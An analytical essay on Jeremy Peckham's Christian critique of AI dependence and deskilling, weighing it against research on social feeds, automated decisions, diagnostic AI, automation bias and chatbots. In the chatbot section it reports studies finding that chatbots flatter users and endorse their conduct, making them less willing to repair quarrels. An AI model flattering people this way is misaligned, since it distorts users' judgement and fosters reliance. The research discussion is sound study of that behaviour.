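# Jeremy Peckham on AI, human agency, dependence and deskilling

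## Peckham's argument that AI users become slaves instead of masters

Jeremy Peckham is a British technology entrepreneur and evangelical Christian who spent much of his career in artificial intelligence. In his book *Masters or Slaves? AI and the Future of Humanity*, published by the Christian publisher IVP in 2021, he warns that people who let AI systems think and decide for them for the sake of convenience diminish themselves and may end up serving products they ought to control. He has restated the case several times since the release of ChatGPT, mostly in articles for church readers, the latest from June 2026.

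Peckham began as a government scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, then moved to the software company Logica. There he directed SUNDIAL, a five-year, €20 million European project on computers that understand speech and hold a dialogue, a technology he now criticises. He founded his first company in 1993 through a management buy-out, using AI technology from Logica, and floated it on the London Stock Exchange in 1996. He has since helped set up several technology companies and sat on their boards. He has served as a church deacon and elder, and he teaches the Bible at his local church. In 2009 he founded a charity that trains pastors in rural Kenya. The Religious Freedom & Business Foundation's *AI & Faith Presentation by Jeremy Peckham 29 April* (2025) lists him as a commissioner on the AI, Faith and Civil Society Commission, a group of senior figures from religious and civic bodies.

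The book has twelve chapters. As Eddy Wu (2021) describes it in *Book Reviews*, for the journal *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, it opens with a short story about a family waking up in a house full of computers. A history of AI follows, then a chapter on whether technology is morally neutral and another on what a human being is. Chapters five to ten take up six parts of human life that Peckham thinks AI threatens:

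- judgement, when people trust machines to decide (his later articles mention loans, parole and medical diagnosis)
- relationships, when people talk to assistants such as Alexa
- freedom and privacy, under surveillance by states and large companies
- moral responsibility, in the case of self-driving vehicles
- the dignity of work
- the sense of what is real, in video games and virtual reality

The last two chapters offer a Christian response and a short "manifesto" for developing and using AI.

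### The image of God

The argument rests on the doctrine, from Genesis 1:26, that God made humans in his image (*imago Dei*). Theologians have long disagreed about what this means. In *Made in His image* (2023), an article drawn partly from the book, Peckham accepts three of their interpretations.

The oldest view is that humans share some of God's attributes. Tertullian named free will, and Augustine named memory, intelligence and will. Later Reformed theologians distinguished the virtues that humanity lost when Adam and Eve disobeyed God, such as holiness, from capacities that everyone still has, such as intelligence and the freedom to choose. Peckham emphasizes reason and moral freedom most. Someone who stops reasoning and choosing no longer uses the capacities that were meant to reflect God. Because Peckham treats free choice as the foundation of moral responsibility, that person is also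 avoiding choices they are responsible for.

In the twentieth century, some theologians argued that being made in God's image is a job. God tells humans to have dominion over the earth, which makes them his deputies, or "vicegerents", much as an ancient king's statues represented him in distant parts of his realm. Peckham adds this view to the older one. He writes that dominion "is not a passive thing". God put Adam in the garden to work it before anything had gone wrong, so work is part of God's design and not a punishment. On this view, people who let their tools take over this work abandon the role God gave them.

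The remaining answer is that God made humans for relationship with himself and with one another. Peckham thinks love must be free to count as love, and that it takes attention and effort. Passivity in relationships means drifting away from people towards whatever is easier to deal with.

Peckham thinks Christians have a further duty, because the New Testament describes God as now restoring the damaged image in believers. In *Is ChatGPT really your friend?* (2024) he writes that people who immerse themselves in technology that diminishes the image are not cooperating with the Holy Spirit. He calls any diminishing of that image an affront to God. This is a much more serious charge than imprudence, which explains why he can be so severe about small things like asking an app to write a prayer.

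### The argument in five steps

Peckham spreads his reasoning over the book and the articles. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. God made humans to reason, to choose, to rule creation on his behalf and to love. (Theological.)
2. Tools change the habits and values of the people who use them, and in time change whole societies. (Empirical.)
3. AI products imitate human reasoning, creativity and company, and people hand these activities over because it is convenient. (Empirical.)
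4. People who stop using a capacity get worse at it. (Empirical.)
5. They come to depend on the product, and its design then governs what they do. (Empirical.) Peckham calls this condition bondage. He also calls it idolatry, because people have come to value convenience more than God. (Theological.)

Peckham makes the argument most briefly in *Chat GPT* (2023), where he warns that people who rely on machines lose mental sharpness and the capacity to empathise. "We have slipped into digital bondage," he concludes. In the 2024 article, he adds the term "proxy agency" for what users give an AI system when it does a cognitive task in their place. He still holds users responsible for the result because, in his view, only humans have moral agency and a machine cannot act by its own will.

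The argument depends mostly on the claim that unused capacities weaken, which Peckham asserted in 2023 without citing research. In *Children and AI* (2026) he does cite research, including a brain-recording study by Ruud van der Weel and Audrey van der Meer, who found that writing by hand produced patterns of brain connectivity linked to learning, while typing did not. The study is decent support for keeping handwriting in schools, but it provides little evidence about whether an adult who already reasons well will stop doing so after a few years of using a chatbot.

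The argument also has a gap, because losing a skill doesn't by itself give a person a master. Plenty of people have forgotten how to do long division, but nobody would say that their calculators rule them. To show that people who lose skills become slaves, Peckham needs someone who profits from their dependence and can steer it, which is why so much of his writing concerns the motives of technology companies.

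### Why he thinks technology is not neutral

Peckham now attacks a view he once held, that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. In a book chapter that the website Christ Over All has reprinted as *An Excerpt from Jeremy Peckham's Masters or Slaves?*, he admits that technologists, himself included, have tended to say this. He says the claim was convenient because it freed them from responsibility for what they invented.

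Peckham concedes that a machine has no moral agency or values of its own, but he denies that its effect on people is neutral, for two reasons. First, people design and sell a product for a purpose, and their values shape what it makes easy. A gun can hold a door open, but its designers made it to kill. Second, the people who use products are fallible, so a design that plays on greed, vanity or insecurity will usually get a response from them.

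Peckham's favourite illustration is the clock. Monks used bells and then early mechanical clocks to keep their hours of prayer. Over the following centuries, timekeeping spread into work and trade. Following the historian David Landes, Peckham says this made possible a civilisation that cares about punctuality and productivity, which the monks had not intended. He contrasts the West, where people live by schedules, with African cultures that he says value events and relationships more than units of time. He has worked in both settings and sees advantages in each.

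Peckham takes from the philosopher Don Ihde the idea that a technology amplifies one thing and reduces another. A telescope shows distant planets but narrows the field of vision. Peckham suggests that ChatGPT might amplify access to knowledge while reducing critical thinking and the ability to tell what is true. The comparison is useful, but an astronomer gets the full field of vision back by stepping away from the eyepiece. If Peckham is right, critical thinking does not come back so easily. The telescope and the clock show that tools reshape habits, sometimes across a continent, but they give no evidence about whether lost critical thinking is hard to recover.

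Peckham draws on two writers who don't argue from theology to answer the objection that anyone who dislikes a technology can leave it alone. The political theorist Langdon Winner observed that switching off your television doesn't remove television from everyone else's conversation. The philosopher David Morrow argued that technologies can make short-sighted choices more tempting and can create problems that no individual's restraint will solve. Morrow's example is overfishing, which would hardly arise if people fished with rods, but factory ships make it profitable for each crew to take too much. His argument is probably the best in the chapter. It explains how a product could leave people worse off even though each of them chose it sensibly, and it doesn't depend on malice or a doctrine of sin.

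Peckham reduces his argument to two questions: what does this technology do for us, and what does it do to us? He says the first is usually easy to answer because speed and convenience are obvious, while the second takes longer because habits form slowly. He also asks why we should use AI at all instead of our own brains or another person.

### Habit and corporate design

Peckham doubts that AI will ever have real intelligence, free thought or consciousness, and his argument does not involve machines rebelling. In 2023 he called chatbots "stochastic parrots", programs that recombine what people have already written. He also held that computers cannot perform abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling, because nobody has a theory of it to encode. He said the danger lies more in people thinking the machines are intelligent than in the machines being intelligent.

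Peckham's argument does not depend on these doubts. Users have more reason to hand over work to a system that can find proofs or write working programs. Progress in AI is therefore evidence against his description of the machines, but it also makes his worry about their users more pressing.

In Peckham's argument, the master is a habit that companies profit from. Firms such as Google and Facebook give their services away and earn money from advertisers, so they gain when people cannot stop using the product. Peckham contrasts this with a toaster, which is also convenient and sold for profit but hardly affects what it means to be human. His 2026 article applies the point to chatbots, quoting the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which described their uptake as "habit formation at an unprecedented scale". The quote is evidence that investors value habitual use, but not that the habit does harm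 or that users would struggle to stop.

For Peckham, mastery means using technology "thoughtfully and intentionally" for tasks where it helps, and he says he does not want people to give it up. But advice to exercise self-control is a weak remedy if companies design products to defeat it, and he seems to know this. In 2023 he wrote that the battle would probably stay lost without a challenge to the business of trading free services for personal data.

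This focus on habit also explains why Peckham is impatient with talk of AI destroying humanity. Shehadi (2023), in *Faith initiative backed by Abu Dhabi peace forum*, reported that the founders of the AI, Faith and Civil Society Commission wanted to stop large technology companies from steering the debate towards existential risk while racing ahead without constraints. Peckham spoke at the Commission's launch in London and said, "We need to change the narrative." In March 2024 he complained that the new British and American AI safety institutes focused too much on future risks and neglected present ones such as biased data, loss of privacy and unjust automated decisions. *Imitating Christ in an Age of AI*, a closely related essay from Christ Over All, refers to "imagined future risks".

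Peckham had a point about the order of events. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026) notes that the first societal harms of language models were teenage suicides, not the biological or cyber attacks that safety researchers had concentrated on. The risk of those attacks may still be real, though, and there is a case for studying a serious risk before it arrives. The same post calls child safety one of the most active areas of AI policymaking, so policymakers are no longer overlooking at least one present harm.

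### Extending abilities without replacing them

Peckham's positive rule is that AI should enhance or extend what people can do and should not replace it. He gives a fair number of examples that pass:

- surgical robots that move more precisely than a trained hand
- robots that find and neutralise mines
- software that spots patterns of fraud or cyber attack in large bodies of data
- "digital twins", virtual models that engineers use to improve wind turbines or factories
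- drug research that would take humans far too long
- prosthetics and other aids for disabled people

In programming, Peckham would have people write the code and AI check it. His view of facial recognition depends on the setting. He considers it harmless when you use it to unlock your own phone, but thinks a state that uses it for mass surveillance infringes the freedom and privacy of people who have no choice about being watched.

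The rule is harder to apply than the list suggests. Peckham accepts AI in drug research because it saves an enormous amount of time, yet he criticizes people for saving time by getting an app to write a prayer or a story. He also welcomes mine-clearing robots, which replace a human completely, so he cannot be objecting to replacement itself. His examples make better sense under a slightly different rule: a machine may take over a task when only the result matters, but not when doing the task is part of what makes it worth doing. Peckham thinks people become better by composing a prayer, which nobody does by scanning a million card payments.

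The rule is plausible on that reading, but it doesn't settle the difficult cases. For example, the same coding tool may extend a professional who only needs the code and replace a student who is supposed to learn by writing it.

### What a reader without the theology can accept

Wu reviewed the book while a doctoral student at a Baptist seminary in North Carolina, and he liked it. He thought Peckham's background gave it a stronger technical foundation than other recent Christian books on AI. But he found the chapter on video games outdated and thought Peckham largely overlooked how varied games are and the communities that form around them. His two more serious objections are philosophical: Peckham describes the effects of AI without first working out what AI is, and he relies on free will without examining the main positions on it.

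The first objection matters because people often delegate without becoming slaves, as when a manager hands decisions to staff or a patient relies on a doctor. If handing work to a machine is different in kind, the difference has to come from what the machine is. In his later articles, Peckham answers that nothing in the machine thinks and that nobody is there to have a relationship with. This combines a claim about current technology with a conviction about the soul, though, and he grants that people who believe the mind arises from the brain alone may reasonably expect machines to match it one day.

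Peckham has added less on free will. In his 2023 article on the image of God, he responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who denies that free will exists, by arguing that moral responsibility depends on it. This explains why free will matters but doesn't show that Harari is wrong. The gap does little harm to Peckham's warning about habit, which depends only on the difference between a person who acts on considered reasons and one who picks up a phone two hundred times a day without meaning to. Someone who thinks that every choice has a cause in the brain can still accept that difference.

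A secular reader can therefore accept much of the argument. Evidence can support or refute the three middle steps, on how tools shape people, why people hand tasks over and what happens to unused abilities. The same is true of the claim that dependence lets companies govern what users do. Such a reader could replace the image of God with the widely shared belief that people have good reason to run their own lives. Others have reached similar conclusions from secular premises. ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, for example, reviews a June 2026 book by the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that technology should help humans and not the other way around.

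If what matters is running one's own life, the obligation to use one's abilities drops out of the argument. Suppose someone fully understands the trade-off, dislikes writing, and happily lets a machine write every letter for the rest of their life. On this view, they have made a choice and there is little more to say. Peckham would say that they had abandoned something God gave them to use, whether or not they ever missed it.

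## Recommendation feeds and automated decisions

Peckham's description of AI as a master fits social media feeds much better than it fits a machine that writes letters, because nobody uses that machine to steer the person who relies on it. The company that runs a feed decides how it selects what each user sees next, and profits when users stay.

### How feeds rank posts

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. When someone opens the app, software gathers a large pool of posts, and a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely that person is to like, share or reply to each one. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It also records how the user reacts, which the company uses to train the next version of the model.

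In 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights it used to rank posts. The formula multiplied the chance that a user would like a post by 0.5 and the chance of a reply by 13.5, then added the results. If there is a 20% chance that you will like a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance that you will reply, those two terms give the photo a score of 0.235. An insult to your political party that you have a 5% chance of liking and a 5% chance of replying to angrily scores 0.7, so it appears above the photo. The formula also gave a weight of minus 74 to the chance that a user would react negatively, for example by asking to see less of such posts. A 1% chance of that would lower the insult's score by 0.74 and put it below the photo. What people see therefore depends heavily on numbers that the company picks, which supports Peckham's view that designers build their values into products.

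In his March 2024 article, Peckham says platforms use algorithms "designed to appeal to our vices, rather than our virtues". He grants that users choose how long to spend and which rabbit holes to go down, but he thinks the design works against them. His June 2026 article compares feeds to gambling. Most swipes turn up little of interest, but an occasional one turns up something delightful. Users keep swiping because they can't predict which one it will be.

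The charge about vices has some support, at least for anger. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for about 800 users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. Of the algorithm's political posts, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest political posts, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they did not prefer its political posts.

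### Do users really have a choice?

The best evidence on self-control comes from a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some participants to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and they were still using the apps less than the control group weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that using the apps now makes people use them more later, as Peckham says of habits.

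Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own use. Nobody paid them to use it, yet it reduced their time on the apps by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. People who are happy with how much they will use the apps in the future have no reason to limit it. The economists fitted a model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

That figure depends on the model, and they ran the experiment in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. But it is large enough that "you can always put the phone down" is a poor answer to Peckham. It also implies that people with perfect self-control would still choose more than two thirds of their current use, which is hard to reconcile with his talk of bondage, though a minority may be in much deeper trouble than the average suggests.

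More recent work suggests that this minority is small. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) found that about 2% of the Instagram users they surveyed had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, while 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted. Anderson and Wood think most heavy users simply have a strong habit, and that calling it an addiction makes people feel less able to change it. Peckham uses "habit" and "addiction" almost interchangeably. A Los Angeles jury's finding that Instagram and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive products to hook young users supports him, but that verdict is about the companies' conduct and the harm to the young, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary adults.

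The philosopher Carina Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. People have authenticity when their beliefs, values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation. They have agency, which Prunkl defines more narrowly than Peckham does, when they can act on those values and have meaningful options to choose from. Feeds mainly threaten authenticity, because users have many other things they could do, but their wish to keep scrolling may not be their own.

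Prunkl describes the philosopher John Christman's test, by which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after thinking it over critically. She concludes that observing users' behavior can't show whether a system manipulates them, so researchers have to ask whether users endorse their decisions on reflection. The experiment with daily limits comes close to doing this, because people who set a limit and keep it are rejecting some of their own scrolling. By this standard, Peckham is right about a substantial part of social media use, but not most of it.

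### Decisions about people

Someone whose bank uses software to turn down their loan can't solve the problem by switching off. Peckham's objection here is about people who may never have used the product, so it doesn't depend on habit or temptation. In Prunkl's terms, it is about agency, because being refused a loan, a job or parole takes away an option.

Peckham objected in 2023 that software builds risk profiles of people without their knowledge, and that they often have no right to appeal against the result. The book adds that training data is often biased by race or gender. According to Wu's review, the book's fifth chapter also warns against relying on AI decisions in the belief that machines are unbiased, because this distances people from one another and treats calculation as human reasoning.

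Software can be racially biased even when it is given no information about race. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

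### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known disaster in this area happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. The state paid parents an advance towards childcare, and they had to cover part of the cost themselves. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a contribution of a few hundred euros had to repay the full amount. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused an ordinary repayment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. Parents lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

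Partway through, in 2013, the tax authority began using a risk model to score applications, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model was trained on correct and incorrect claims, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but received no explanation of their scores. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

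In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the courts for upholding it. The government resigned the following month. It had promised victims at least €30,000 each, and the state has since recognised well over 30,000 victims.

I would say the repayment rule, not automation, was the main reason families were ruined. The rule was older than the model.

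Officials also did a lot of harm without any software. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency before establishing what any of them had done wrong. The model added to the harm by directing suspicion disproportionately at people without Dutch nationality. Human review was no protection because the reviewing official saw a high score without reasons and so could not question it.

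The scandal also complicates Peckham's point about appeals. Many Dutch parents appealed, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading. A right of appeal helps only if the judge can examine how the decision was made and is willing to question the rule behind it.

### Are human decisions any better?

Defenders of automation reply that people are biased too. The law professors Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this the "Awful Human Argument", and it has good evidence behind it. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. They estimated that following the algorithm could cut pretrial crime, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.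 It could achieve similar gains while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and real judges might ignore the advice or follow it selectively, but it seriously challenges the assumption that human judgement is fairer.

Solove and Matsumi think the argument is far too optimistic about decisions that concern people. They think machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans, bias often remains when machines take over, and the differences matter most when a decision calls for moral judgement. Predicting whether a defendant will turn up in court is a fairly well-defined task, but deciding whether a mother with a missing receipt deserves to lose a year's benefit is not, and a more accurate risk score would not have settled it.

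Peckham is right that nobody should trust a machine just because it is a machine, but his objections don't show that people should make all these decisions themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the hospital program and work out how to fix it because they had its scores and the patients' records. Nobody can test a loan officer's hunches this way. Software loses this advantage when an organisation keeps it secret, so Peckham's complaint about unseen profiling may be his most important.

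### Diagnosis and abduction

Medicine provides a test of a different part of Peckham's case, his claim that AI has "no intelligence at all". In 2023 he based this claim on abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction infers what would explain a puzzling fact. Suppose a young woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding, and antimicrobial drugs don't help. An infection would explain the swelling but not the failure of the drugs, so a doctor considers a tumour and orders a scan or biopsy that could confirm it.

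Peckham held that programmers would need a theory of abduction before they could encode it. He gave medical diagnosis as a good example of clinicians using abduction.

Microsoft has since tested AI on this kind of task. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient and must ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it.

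Their system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates it after each finding. Another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading theory and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for errors. Together, these roles are a very good description of abduction in a hospital.

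The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on the hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

More important for Peckham's argument, the 2025 version of the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right without the panel. With the panel it got 79.9%, and the tests cost less than a third as much. So the panel mostly reduced the cost of testing. Most of the ability to find the right explanation was already in o3, which had learned it from data without anyone needing a theory of abduction.

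The comparison supports only limited conclusions about medicine. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that real hospitals would send such cases to specialists or a team, not to generalists like those in the study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish an effect on patients. A blog post from M3 Global Research describes another 2026 study, in which language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible, an error in abduction to which doctors are also prone.

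Even so, Peckham's 2023 claim does not hold. He used diagnosis as his example of what machines lack, and a machine now does it better than the generalists in the study. He could still argue that the system doesn't understand what it is doing, which accuracy scores can't settle. He could also argue that abduction at its most creative invents new explanations, whereas diagnosis usually picks from known diseases, but that would make diagnosis the wrong example.

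### What happens to the doctor's skill

The better these systems get, the more reasonable it becomes to rely on them, and the harder it is to notice when they are wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

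Those radiologists still had their skills but failed to use them. Peckham worries more that the skills themselves will fade, which Prunkl lists among the threats to agency as a loss of competence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) looked for this loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

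Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

It is still only one observational study. The patients before and after were different people, and something else may have changed at the same time. For instance, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also a very short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit that might wear off quickly.

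The evidence that the software helps while it is switched on is much stronger. Shahab Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Both findings can be true, since a patient may benefit from a doctor's use of AI but be worse off with that doctor when the system fails.

With AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was higher than their unaided rate at the time, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they started using AI. If the decline in skill was real, the AI may have partly offset a loss that it had caused.

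This complicates Peckham's advice. In *Living virtuously with AI chatbots* (2025), Peckham praises AI that assists radiologists with basic tasks without replacing them or their expertise. The colonoscopy software assists doctors in this way. It marks a spot on the screen, and the doctor still steers the instrument and decides what to remove. If doctors lose skill even with a tool like this, limiting AI to an assisting role is not enough to protect their abilities, and hospitals would need to have doctors practise regularly without it.

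## Digital assistants and chatbots

When Peckham wrote his book, he had in mind assistants like Alexa, which could set a timer, play a song or answer a simple question. He already thought that talking to them changed people. According to Wu's review, Peckham warns in the sixth chapter that giving assistants human, often female, personalities distorts emotional attachment and may even persuade people that they owe the machine ethical treatment.

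The book also contains a table on assistants, which Peckham reprinted in his March 2024 article. One column lists marks of authentic relationships, such as love, listening and empathy. The next lists what assistants may do to their users: people speak abruptly, lose focus, reflect less, accept answers unquestioningly and rely on the device. They may come to prefer it to other people because it doesn't answer back. A third column has questions for readers to ask themselves, including "Can I live without it?", and the last one offers choices:

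- prefer meeting face to face
- use text search and a neutral search engine instead of an assistant
- limit use
- ask whether there is another, more human way to do the task
- avoid the assistant altogether

The table is an aid to self-examination, and Peckham gives no evidence in it that assistants have these effects. But the advice about search engines is specific enough to test.

ChatGPT gave Peckham much more to criticise than Alexa had, because people could ask it to write their essays. In *AI, humanity and Christian ministry*, he says people easily credit it with intelligence because they have only ever conversed with other humans, so they treat anything that converses as if it were human. By June 2026 he was writing mostly about children. He recalls a boy at Reading School asking him, "Does AI have a personality because it's always happy to see me?" Peckham answers that the friendliness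 is an illusion companies produce by training chatbots on the replies people prefer.

### An app that writes a prayer

Peckham's favourite example is an app that writes a prayer or a sermon. He complains that chatbots make things up, but his main objection would apply even if the text were excellent. Sometimes the text is quite good. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the New Testament scholar Todd Brewer asked it for a Christmas sermon quoting Karl Barth, Martin Luther, Irenaeus and Barack Obama. Fortune (2023) reported that Brewer thought the result was better than several Christmas sermons he had heard.

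Peckham thinks that someone who gets an app to write a prayer has stopped seeking words from the Holy Spirit and listening for his prompting. They have left their God-given creativity unused and made the machine a "proxy author and thinker". Someone who asks an app a question about faith misses a chance to ask a pastor or friend. In his view, these people also show their children and their church that they value convenience more than these things. An essay in The Christian Century makes a similar point. Its writer thinks AI may one day write better prayers than Thomas Cranmer, who created the first Book of Common Prayer, but still asks what people would be giving up.

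Cranmer is an awkward example, though. Anglicans have prayed in his words for centuries, and few would say they weren't really praying because they hadn't written the text. Peckham could reply, as he objects elsewhere, that a chatbot's words are not the thoughts of any identifiable person. That does distinguish a chatbot from a prayer book, but it concerns where the words come from, not whether the person praying is losing an ability.

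Sermons are a harder case for Peckham, because a congregation listens to them. For *Clergy grapple with the ethics of using AI to write sermons*, Prichep (2025) spoke to Naomi Sease Carriker, who decided not to preach a sermon written by AI but uses it to start or finish a draft. She sees no reason why the Holy Spirit couldn't work through AI. Other clergy told Prichep that it leaves them more time for pastoral care. Peckham asks whether God cares more about our using our brains or about "freeing up time", as though that time had no use. A pastor who spends it at a hospital bedside is acting on Peckham's own doctrine of relationship.

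Peckham's argument is stronger in the case of a preacher who stops studying the Bible because an app will summarise it. Even then, a lot depends on what people do with the text the app produces. At Yale Divinity School, Tisa Wenger had students ask ChatGPT for a sermon in the style of a nineteenth-century preacher and then criticise it. Christian Today's *Seminaries prompt students to ask* quotes her as saying that their papers seemed more creative as a result.

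### Do people come to depend on chatbots?

Apart from his theology, Peckham makes three claims that need different evidence: people come to depend on assistants, they lose skills they had, and young people who use assistants never gain those skills.

In his 2026 article, Peckham says chatbots can be addictive because they are "affirming, easy to use and uncritical". He cites two good studies, but neither shows addiction.

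Peckham quotes the October 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), which reported that chatbots affirm users' actions 50% more than humans do. The final version, published in *Science* in 2026, gives 49%, averaged over 11 models. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models' responses supported the poster in 51% of them.

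The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who heard endorsement felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Because the assignment was random, the chatbot's attitude caused the difference, but without a neutral chatbot for comparison, some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them stubborn.

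This is fairly strong support for Peckham's worry about judgement. The evidence for the "dependence" in the title is weaker. After a single exchange, people who had received flattering replies said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions, but nobody checked whether they did. Wanting to go back to an agreeable adviser is a normal reaction and could be how a habit starts, but it is much weaker than bondage.

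The experiments also suggest that Peckham, who worries most about machines that seem human, may be focusing on the wrong feature. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how right people thought they were, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person. Flattery had a bigger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which fits Peckham's earlier warning about trusting machines because they seem unbiased.

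Peckham's other source is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025). The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

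Peckham quotes the researchers' finding that heavier daily use "correlated with higher loneliness, dependence, and problematic use". The quotation is accurate, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and those who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Average use was also only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

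The effects of the assigned groups were small, and some count against Peckham's argument. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than people using text. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points on a four-point scale) but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which was itself affected by the type of chatbot. The advantage of a voice also faded with longer use.

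Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one is worse than not using one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) that included a comparison group. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

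That result counts against the view that companions are addictive by nature, but people told to use a chatbot for three weeks may differ from those who seek one out because they are lonely. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that companions relieve loneliness for a while but that continued use may deepen people's disconnection from others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Researchers also don't yet have a good measure of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of depending on AI did not match measures based on time spent.

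There is good evidence that flattering chatbots can distort people's judgement of their own quarrels, but much weaker evidence that ordinary users become dependent on chatbots.

### Thinking and dignity at work

Peckham applied his worry about lost skills to working adults in October 2025, when the Church of England was calling for a national conversation about AI and jobs. He told Premier Christian News that overreliance on AI could weaken critical thinking. Mena's *Church of England calls for national conversation on AI* quotes him as saying, "Work gives us purpose and dignity, something no machine can replicate." He also thought people often overstated AI's overall impact, yet he called it a "massive unprecedented social experiment" and hoped the bubble would burst. These remarks are consistent only if he meant that people overstated AI's benefits rather than its effects on people.

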